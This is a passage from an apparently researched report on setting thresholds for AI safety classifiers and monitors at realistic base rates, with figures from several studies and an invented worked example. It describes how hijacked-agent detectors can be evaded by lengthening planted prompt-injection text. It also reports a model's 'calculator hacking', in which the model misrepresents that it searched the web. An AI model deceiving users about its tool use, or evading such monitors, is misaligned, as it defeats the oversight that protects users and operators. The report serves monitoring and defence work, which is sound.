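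The researchers then reset only the probe's threshold, using eight randomly chosen labelled videos and repeating the draw 200 times. In seven test settings with base rates between 13% and 29%, this closed 92.7% of the average gap in accuracy between the old threshold and the best possible one. In five settings with a base rate of 50%, the old threshold was already within 0.8 percentage points of the best, and resetting it lowered accuracy, probably because the error from such a small sample outweighed the small possible gain. A developer who doesn't know the base rate cannot tell in advance whether resetting the threshold will help.

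The 92.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Eight labelled videos can supply hundreds of labels, because each video contains many windows (about 93 on average in the benchmark above). In the seven shifted settings, even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready", so most of the improvement came from learning that positives were the minority. Resetting the threshold by Youden's J on the same eight videos raised accuracy on the new benchmark only to 69.6%, compared with 86.5% for a method that adjusts the probabilities to the new data.

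If one in a thousand of a company's transcripts is unsafe, a random sample of eight would contain no unsafe transcripts 99% of the time. Such a sample would suggest that unsafe transcripts are rare, but it would not help the company choose between a threshold suited to a base rate of 1% and one suited to 0.01%.

### Predicting the base rate before release

A company may also want to set a threshold before a new AI model has any users. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rough forecast, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse on a benchmark by the share of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests. Such requests made up 0.05% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so the forecast failure rate is about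 one in 90,000. For sexual content, 15.2% times 5.93% gives about one in 110. The paper's own table has a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. The forecast assumes that the model fails to refuse real requests as often as it fails to refuse the benchmark's.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated rates of misbehaviour more directly. They took random conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next response. Language-model graders checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tools. The share of responses that a grader flagged was the forecast. After release, the same graders measured the rates in real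 use.

The researchers preregistered their forecasts and tests for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. They compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used the previous model's rates unchanged. The other extrapolated from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

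Across this release and two earlier ones, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories that the existing tests also covered, the simulation was right about 92% of these changes, compared with 54% for the tests. The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates.

But the simulation did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4 it scored better in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It beat the extrapolation from existing tests (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate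 was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. The previous model's rate is a good first guess, and simulation helps mainly when behaviour changes.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For normal scores with means 0 and 2 and σ = 1, a 2.5-fold underestimate puts the threshold 0.46 points too high, and a 21-fold underestimate puts it 1.52 points too high.

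The forecasts also predict how often graders flag responses, which may differ from the true base rate. The measured rate for self-harm content, for example, was 3.7 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 4 in 100,000 harmless responses would produce a rate that high even if the model never misbehaved. Because the forecast and the outcome relied on the same graders, false alarms would raise both, and the two could agree closely even if both overstated the true rate.

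Outside researchers can run a similar simulation with WildChat instead of OpenAI's private data. The average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations.

Very rare behaviours are still likely to go undetected. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of responses, or one in 35,000, assuming that their audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to provoke such failures and correcting for this afterwards, much as one can with high-scoring transcripts. Even this would not work if a new model can do things that users never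 asked of the old one, because the old conversations would give it no opportunity to fail while doing them.

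## What tests of safety classifiers show at realistic base rates

Published tests of safety classifiers usually contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than ordinary use would. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki examined eleven evaluations of detectors that check the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs of an attack or other abnormal behaviour. An attacker can hijack an agent by, for example, hiding instructions in an email it reads. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source.

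### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors on 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions from AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck has its own rule for flagging a session. The last two columns show the results if attackers hijack 2% of sessions and the TPR and FPR stay the same.

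| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool names and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 58 |
| Word-frequency model on the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 233 |
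| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 324 |

The logistic regression raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, so using it is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. For the neural network, a miss has to be more than about 3 times as bad. The logistic regression catches more attacks than the neural network, but it is the better choice of the two only if a miss is more than about 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

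Although precision is low, a reviewer who read every session the logistic regression flagged would find 77% of the attacks by reading a fifth of the sessions. Attacks are nearly four times as common among the flagged sessions as in a random sample.

### The mix of harmless cases

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector is run on. Of the 825 harmless sessions, 225 were hard negatives, meaning they were difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 39% of these and 12% of the others. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 3.9% if all harmless sessions were hard negatives and 11.7% if none were. With no hard negatives, the attack rate would have to fall to about 0.6% to bring precision down to 3.9%.

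A company that knows its base rate exactly can therefore still misjudge its detector's precision by a factor of three. The proportion of hard negatives in the test pool came from the benchmark's design, and nobody knows the proportion in a given company's traffic. For this reason, Abbasi and colleagues recommend that researchers report the false positive rate separately for each kind of negative.

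### Detectors on a second benchmark

The calculations for a 2% attack rate assume that the detector still works on new data. To test this, Abbasi and colleagues ran the same detectors on recorded sessions from five commercial models in the AgentDojo benchmark, 2,294 with a successful attack and 392 without an attack. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. Detectors of the same designs trained on other AgentDojo tasks had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.996, so the sessions do contain evidence of attacks that a detector can use.

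The word-frequency model was almost perfect on AgentDrift, but largely because the different kinds of session came from different templates. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, the model flagged nothing at its original threshold.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama. But it flagged 17% of the benign sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged 3.8% of the benign sessions, which gives a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. The 32% estimate is based on about 15 false alarms and has a confidence interval of 20% to 59%. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results may overstate its performance.

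Thresholds failed even where detectors kept some ability to rank cases. When the researchers held out one domain of AgentDrift, such as email or coding, together with all its tools, the logistic regression's false positive rate (FPR) in that domain rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the detector's usual share of alerts reduced the FPR to 22–31%. But the researchers calculated that with this reset, at a 2% attack rate, the neural network would catch only 12–27% of attacks.

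Attackers may also change their methods. Both detectors relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can control. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the logistic regression's TPR from 77% to 3% and the neural network's from 68% to zero. (The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.)

### Predicting misconduct from its early steps

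*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that a sequence of actions will end in something unethical. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a university employee who plans to favour preselected PhD applicants first revises how applications are scored and discusses which applicants suit which faculty members. GPT-5-mini wrote matching ethical and unethical sequences for tasks in five domains, so half of the test cases are unethical.

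The researchers then calculated precision at a base rate of 8%. They considered a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical sequences and had at least 70% precision. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both criteria. The table shows four of these models, one with and without its reasoning mode. F1 is the average over the five domains on the balanced set.

| Model | F1, balanced set | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
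|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 0.796 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.727 | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.627 | 45% | 83% |

Gemma has the highest F1 on the balanced set, but its miss rate and precision imply a false positive rate of about 14%, so at a base rate of 8% about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.4 flagged no ethical sequences. On the balanced set, Gemma is a better monitor than GPT-5.4 even if a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm, but at 8% it is better only if a miss is at least about ten times as bad.

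The choice of base rate also affects what the benchmark implies about reasoning. *PreAct-Bench* reports that reasoning makes monitors worse, and by F1 this is true of Qwen3 8B. But the FPRs implied by the table are about 7% without reasoning and 1% with it. If both errors are equally bad, reasoning would cut the error rate at a base rate of 8% from about 9% to 4.5%. Never flagging anything would give 8%. (Qwen3 30B does worse with reasoning at either base rate, because it misses far more and its precision hardly changes.)

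No model met both criteria overall, but GPT-5.4 met them in the academic domain, where it missed 22% of unethical sequences and raised no false alarms. The criteria also depend on the base rate. A monitor that just met both at a base rate of 8%, with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 2.8%, would have a precision of only 21% at a base rate of 1%.

### Judges that do not know what to look for

A company may want to catch manipulation without knowing what form it will take. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied ten kinds of hidden intention in language models' responses, including covert advertising, emotional manipulation and insecure code. They had two small models produce responses to 4,000 prompts, half with a hidden intention and half without. Language-model judges then assessed the responses, using a prompt that either described the specific manipulation to look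 for or asked about manipulation in general.

The table shows average error rates over the ten categories. The precision figures follow from these averages at a base rate of 1%.

| Judge | Misses / false alarms, specific prompt | Misses / false alarms, general prompt | Precision at 1%, specific | Precision at 1%, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 20% / 19% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 27% / 10% | 7% | 7% |
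| o3 | 22% / 10% | 52% / 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | 2% / 66% | 6% | 1.5% |

Srivastav and colleagues also plot precision against prevalence for each category, and in every category precision falls steeply as prevalence falls. On the balanced set, GPT-4.1 detected 99% of cases of excessive caution with a precision of 82%. At a prevalence of 5%, the same error rates give a precision of about 19%.

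With the general prompt, o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions, which the researchers count as a severe failure. Most of the change looks like a stricter threshold, however. If we assume normal scores with equal spread, as in the earlier examples, the distance between the two classes fell only from about 2.0 to 1.8 standard deviations. For Claude Opus 4 it fell from 2.5 to 1.6, so that judge became worse at telling the classes apart, and it also flagged much more readily.

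When the researchers gave o3 the definitions of all ten categories at once, its F1 on the balanced set rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The share of cases it missed fell to 33%, but its FPR rose from 3% to 13%. At a base rate of 1%, this would lower its precision from about 14% to 5%. Someone who chose between the prompts by F1 on the balanced set would pick the one that sends reviewers about four times as many false alarms.

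The test was easy in that each manipulation was overt and contained in a single response. But it may also have been too strict, because some responses may have contained a second, unlabelled kind of manipulation, and correctly flagging it would have counted as a false alarm.

### A default threshold of 0.5

Many safety classifiers flag a text when their score for "unsafe" reaches 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested other thresholds on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two dedicated safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1. For Gemma 3 27B, a general language model used as a classifier, the threshold hardly affected F1.

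This is good evidence that the two classifiers' scores are too low on these texts. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half of the highest attainable F1, which on a balanced set means between 0.33 and 0.5, because flagging everything already gives an F1 of 0.67. (The classes are balanced in two of the benchmark's three parts.)

The result is a reason to doubt the default threshold of 0.5, but it is much weaker evidence that a company should use 0.1. If unsafe text is rare in the company's traffic, and missing unsafe text is as bad as flagging safe text, the best threshold will be far higher than the one that maximises F1 on balanced data.

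Tasawong and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the base rate and, for random scores, equals the share of positives. This complicates comparisons between parts of the benchmark. The measure was about 36 points lower on prompts that require knowledge of local taboos than on other culturally specific prompts, and they attribute the drop to the classifiers' poor understanding of local culture. But the harder part of the benchmark has more texts labelled "sensitive", which count as safe when they are prompts, so a lower share of positives may account for some of the drop.

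### A benchmark without safe text

A threshold can look excellent on a benchmark with no safe cases and still be unusable in practice. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They fitted its thresholds on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 harmful prompts, 505 of them labelled "crime". At that base rate of 97%, almost any score justifies a flag, and the threshold for crime fell to 0.025. The classifier then scored 0.93 on F1 pooled over all labels, but a rule that labelled every prompt as crime scored 0.91 on part of the same benchmark.

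The researchers discovered the problem when they tried the thresholds on a different collection, which included safe text, and the classifier flagged 100% of the safe text. They refitted the thresholds on half of this collection, in which 1,741 of 4,522 texts were safe, and tested them on the other half.

| Thresholds fitted on | FPR on safe text | F1 on the mixed collection, average of categories | F1 on *Gadzi Język*, average of categories |
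|---|---|---|---|
| *Gadzi Język* | 100% | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| The mixed collection | 5.5% | 0.952 | 0.496 |

This is the strongest case for balanced sets in these studies. But the refit made the classifier worse on the adversarial prompts in *Gadzi Język*. The improvement on the mixed collection may also be slightly exaggerated, because about 5% of its texts were in the training data.

The refit revealed the false alarms, but the threshold was still not right for ordinary use. If 2% of texts are harmful, a classifier with an FPR of 5.5% has a precision of at most 27%, even if it catches every harmful text. The FPR also varied with the kind of negative. At the refitted thresholds, the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the negatives in a cyberbullying benchmark, 36% of the harmless prompts in a machine-translated set and 86% of the neutral posts from a Polish social network, many of which were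 profane. A company that sets a limit on false alarms should therefore measure the FPR on safe text from its own users.

### Training with few unsafe examples

Balancing the training data is a separate choice from balancing the test data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. Some training sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives. Others had the same few positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five best probes.

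| Task | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

Discarding negatives to balance the training set harms performance when there are only a handful of positives. A balanced set with three spam emails has only three legitimate ones, which show very little about how legitimate email varies. Keeping the extra negatives helped less reliably on new kinds of data. On text messages, they raised the spam probes' AUROC by 0.012 for small numbers of positives but lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives lowered both measures.

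Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the two classes equal total weight when training the linear probes, so ten spam emails counted as much as 1,750 legitimate ones. The probes' probabilities therefore suit a base rate of 50%, despite the extra negatives, and still need correcting for ordinary use, where spam is rare.

The test sets in this study contained equal numbers of each class. This balance affects neither measure, but a false positive rate of 1% is too high when the target behaviour is very rare.

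A developer with few positive examples can also have a language model write more. Doubling the positives with generated text raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by about 10 points on the spam task, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

### Measured and assumed base rates

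Most of the low base rates in these studies are assumptions. The next table compares them with the share of positives in the test data.

| Study | Positives in the test data | Base rate considered for ordinary use | Origin of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | 50% and 85% | 1% to 10% | Assumed |
| *PreAct-Bench* | 50% | 8% | Measured for users' requests, assumed for models' behaviour |
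| Srivastav and colleagues | 50% | 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Assumed |
| Tasawong and colleagues | about 50% in two of three parts | None | |
| Górski and colleagues | 97% crime in one set, about 60% harmful in the other | A few per cent, for another classifier | Inferred from real traffic |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 50% | None | |

The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is a rate of malicious requests, taken from earlier studies of what people ask chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that this is not the rate at which models misbehave and call it the closest available proxy. It could be far too high, since in OpenAI's study of misbehaviour after release, even "calculator hacking" appeared in only about 0.035% of responses. For hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues chose 1% as the lowest base rate in their range because of the size of their test pools. At a base rate of 0.1%, the logistic regression's precision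 would be 0.4%.

Górski and colleagues quote another team's published figures from real use of Bielik Guard, a Polish classifier. It flagged 2.83% of a private stream of 3,000 prompts, and 77.7% of its flags were correct. At least 2.2% or so of the prompts were therefore harmful by that team's standard. The full share is unknown because the team did not report how many harmful prompts the classifier missed.

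The same traffic allows a rare comparison between enriched test data and ordinary use. On a benchmark in which 44% of prompts were harmful, a rival classifier, HerBERT-PL-Guard, had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.48 for Bielik Guard. In the real traffic, 31.6% of HerBERT-PL-Guard's flags were correct, compared with 77.7% of Bielik Guard's. The lower base rate probably explains part of this reversal, but the two sets also contained different kinds of prompt, and the classifiers use different definitions of harm. HerBERT-PL-Guard may also have caught harmful prompts that Bielik Guard missed, which precision does not measure.

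## Setting a threshold for a safety classifier, step by step

This example and its numbers are invented. A company's AI agents produce one million transcripts a day. Based on past incidents, the company believes that between 0.001% and 0.1% of them, or 10 to 1,000 a day, are unsafe. Its safety classifier scores each transcript from 0 to 100, and employees will read every transcript it flags. The company has tested the classifier on a balanced set of 10,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe transcripts.

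### Costs, error rates and daily alarms

The company first sets the cost ratio. A review takes ten minutes, and the managers decide they would accept 200 wasted reviews, about 33 hours of work, to catch one more unsafe transcript, so the ratio is 200.

Next, the company tabulates the error rates at a few thresholds.

| Threshold | Unsafe transcripts flagged | Safe transcripts flagged | TPR | FPR |
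|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9,500 | 100 | 95% | 1% |
| 70 | 8,500 | 20 | 85% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 7,000 | 4 | 70% | 0.04% |
| 90 | 5,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.01% |

It can then calculate the expected daily loss, measured in wasted reviews, at any base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, for example, there are 100 unsafe transcripts a day. A threshold of 70 misses 15 of them, which is as bad as 3,000 wasted reviews, and causes about 2,000 false alarms, so the total loss is about 5,000. The next table gives the daily losses.

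| Threshold | Cost at π = 0.001% | Cost at π = 0.01% | Cost at π = 0.1% | Flags per day over this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10,100 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 to 10,900 |
| 70 | 2,300 | 5,000 | 32,000 | 2,000 to 2,800 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 6,400 | 60,400 | 410 to 1,100 |
| 90 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 100,100 | 105 to 600 |
| Flag nothing | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

The best threshold is 80 at the lowest base rate, 70 at the middle one and 60 at the highest. At the lowest base rate, thresholds of 60 and 70 are both worse than having no classifier.

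### Where the best threshold changes

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 raises the TPR by 10 percentage points and the FPR by 0.8 points. The gain equals the loss when the odds against an unsafe transcript are 200 × 10/0.8, or 2,500 to 1, which is a base rate of 0.04%. For lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, the break-even base rate is 0.0053%. A threshold of 90 would be better than 80 only at base rates below 0.00075%, which is outside the company's range.

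The company therefore needs to know only whether the base rate is below 0.0053%, above 0.04% or in between. If it considers every tenfold range of base rates equally likely, the expected base rate is about 0.02%, and a threshold of 70 has the lowest expected loss. That loss is equivalent to about 8,500 wasted reviews a day on average, compared with 12,100 for a threshold of 60 and 13,300 for 80.

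A company that wanted to limit its worst-case cost would plan for a base rate of 0.1% and choose a threshold of 60. A company that maximised balanced accuracy on the test set would also choose 60. But that threshold means at least 10,000 reviews a day, which take nearly 1,700 hours. The invented company chooses 70, which takes 330 to 480 hours a day.

Whoever sets the threshold should check how much the choice depends on uncertain inputs before relying on it. At the mean base rate, a threshold of 70 remains the best of the four as long as a miss is between about 50 and 370 times as bad as a false alarm. The 20 false alarms in the test are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 0.12% to 0.31%, but no value in that range changes the choice.

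The company will soon be able to tell from the reviews whether to move the threshold. If the TPR is still 85%, reviewers will find about 340 unsafe transcripts a day at a base rate of 0.04%, and about 45 at 0.0053%. The company should lower the threshold to 60 if they regularly find more than 340, and raise it to 80 if they find fewer than 45.

### A second stage needs its own threshold

Suppose the company also wants to block unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Human reviewers are too slow for this, so the company adds a second classifier that is more accurate but more expensive. The original classifier, with its threshold at 60, screens everything, and the second decides which of the flagged actions to block. A wrongful block interrupts a customer's work, which the company considers as bad as 20 wasted reviews. A miss is still as bad as 200 wasted reviews, so at this stage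 a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block.

At a base rate of 0.01%, the first stage sends 95 unsafe transcripts and about 10,000 safe ones to the second classifier. The second classifier therefore works at a base rate of about 0.94%, or odds of 105 to 1 against a transcript being unsafe. Dividing those odds by the cost ratio gives the likelihood ratio at which the second classifier should block a transcript, about 10.5.

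On a balanced set with the same costs, the required likelihood ratio would be 0.1, so a threshold chosen on that set would block far too often. If the second classifier screened all traffic by itself, it would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The first stage lowers that requirement because its flag is 95 times as probable for an unsafe transcript as for a safe one.

The best threshold for the second classifier depends on the threshold set for the first. With the first threshold at 70, only 2,000 safe transcripts and 85 unsafe ones reach the second classifier, and the required likelihood ratio falls to 2.4.

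If the second classifier flags 90% of the unsafe transcripts that reach it and 2% of the safe ones, it blocks about 85 unsafe actions and 200 safe ones a day. The original classifier alone, at a threshold of 70, would catch about as many unsafe transcripts but raise ten times as many false alarms. If the second classifier costs 100 times as much per transcript as the first, the two-stage system costs 2% as much as running the second classifier on every transcript.

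### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 2% false positive rate must hold for the safe transcripts that reach the second stage, which are the ones that look most like unsafe transcripts. For example, both classifiers may wrongly flag an agent that deletes files with permission. Suppose the second classifier flags 2% of safe transcripts in a general sample but 20% of those that the first stage has flagged. It then blocks 2,000 safe actions a day instead of 200, precision falls from 30% to 4%, and the pair is no better than the original classifier alone at 70.

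Correlated errors also weaken the evidence behind each score. Say a narrow range of second-stage scores contains 10.5% of unsafe transcripts and 1% of safe ones in the general sample. Its likelihood ratio is 10.5, just enough to justify a block. If, among transcripts the first stage flagged, the same range contains 10.5% of the unsafe ones but 4% of the safe ones, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.6 and the company should not block. It can avoid using the wrong ratio by measuring the second classifier's error rates on transcripts that the first stage has flagged.

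Two classifiers in sequence catch more unsafe transcripts when they miss the same ones. If the first stage catches 95% of unsafe transcripts and the second would catch 90% of all of them, the pair catches 85.5% when their misses are independent, but 90% when the second would miss every transcript that the first misses.

Adding a weak first stage can improve on a strong classifier alone when the two make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that some two-stage systems did slightly better than their stronger classifier alone. They think this is because the weak classifier removed many of the strong one's false alarms and few of its correct flags. They also warn that this advantage may disappear under attack, because a request that fools the weak classifier never reaches the strong one.

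Developers try to keep errors independent for this reason. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to handle dangerous biology requests safely, and does this separately from training its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards".

### Traffic and cost figures from Anthropic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. An exchange classifier reads a model's response together with the conversation that led to it. In the last version, the first stage is a probe, which reuses computation the model has already done. The last column shows the number of serious weaknesses hired attackers found.

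| System | Sent to second stage | Refused on real traffic | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | no second stage | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | no second stage | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | about 10% | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

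For the third system, the researchers set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier tests. They set the second stage's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. This limits misses at the first stage and flags at the second without using an estimate of the base rate. The two single-stage systems had the same 0.1% target on WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

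A formula from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues accounts for most of the compute figures. Total compute is the first stage's compute plus f times the second's, where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful traffic, which they assume is negligible. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on 10%, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of running the larger one on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, the total falls to 5.5%, about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction the paper reports. The earlier drop in the table, from 150 to 27.8, came more from a newer model and faster software, since updating the larger classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three.

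The probe system's figures come from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the classifiers ran in the background. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If 0.001% of queries were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes, and if 0.01% were harmful, at least 80% would be. If 0.05% or more were harmful, every refusal could be correct.

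Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but the starting rate of 0.38% is from the original 2025 system. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the first system in the table, but higher than that of the third.

The counts of serious weaknesses are too small to rank the systems. One serious weakness in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of all the other systems. The counts also can't be used as miss rates to calculate expected cost, because they measure how often people who are trying to break the system succeed.

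Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe's rankings of cases were less similar to an external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings were to each other, which may explain why combining the probe with an external classifier worked well. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is weak evidence about whether the classifiers raise the same false alarms on ordinary traffic.

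### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI divide the work

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set the threshold of a probe for cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They measure these rates on the data used to choose the threshold, and give the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. The probe should therefore flag a prompt when its likelihood ratio is above 10. These weights suit a company that considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm if 1% of prompts are attacks, and 1,000 times as bad if 0.01% are.

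An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1, which raises the required likelihood ratio to 50. The results for the probe the researchers selected are below.

| Weight of a miss | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, harmless security questions | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 70% |

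Even at the stricter setting, the probe would wrongly flag about 2,000 of a million ordinary prompts, so the researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of test prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and one such cascade did better than the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, most of the error bars overlap.

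The upper threshold in such a cascade has to be very high when attacks are rare, because the probe acts on scores above it without a second check. At a base rate of 0.01% and a cost ratio of 10, the invented company would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to let this first stage block an action.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes a first stage that screens for topic rather than harm, using fast classifiers to flag conversations about the biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics OpenAI monitors. If any of them flags a conversation, a reasoning model checks the content and blocks high-risk responses. Harmless homework about viruses reaches this second stage by design, so the base rate of harm there depends on how many users ask about biology for ordinary reasons. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read activations and pause the response while a separate check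 decides whether it is harmful.

An outside group, SecureBio, tested the model with its safeguards on biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Correct refusals rose by 16.7 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.7, a ratio of 4.5. If 1% of biology requests deserved refusal, there would be 99 benign requests for each of those, and the new system would be better only if a miss were at least 22 times (99 ÷ 4.5) as bad as a wrongful refusal. Most people would probably accept that for biological weapons. The figures include refusals by the model itself, so they do not measure the classifiers alone.

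### What an evaluation report should contain

A user with a different base rate needs the TPR and FPR at several thresholds. The FPR can't be calculated from precision and recall unless the report also gives the share of positives in the test set. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives its topic classifier a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% at telling biology conversations from others. These figures imply an FPR of 34% if half of the test conversations were about biology, 3.8% if 10% were, and 0.35% if 1% were. With a million non-biology conversations a day, the classifier would wrongly send 340,000 to the second stage at the highest of these FPRs and 3,500 at the lowest.

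The invented company could publish this table, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision at π = 0.001% | at 0.01% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% (94.6–95.4) | 1% (0.8–1.2) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 70 | 85% (84.3–85.7) | 0.2% (0.12–0.31) | 0.4% | 4% | 30% |
| 80 | 70% (69.1–70.9) | 0.04% (0.01–0.10) | 1.7% | 15% | 64% |
| 90 | 50% (49.0–51.0) | 0.01% (0.0003–0.06) | 5% | 33% | 83% |

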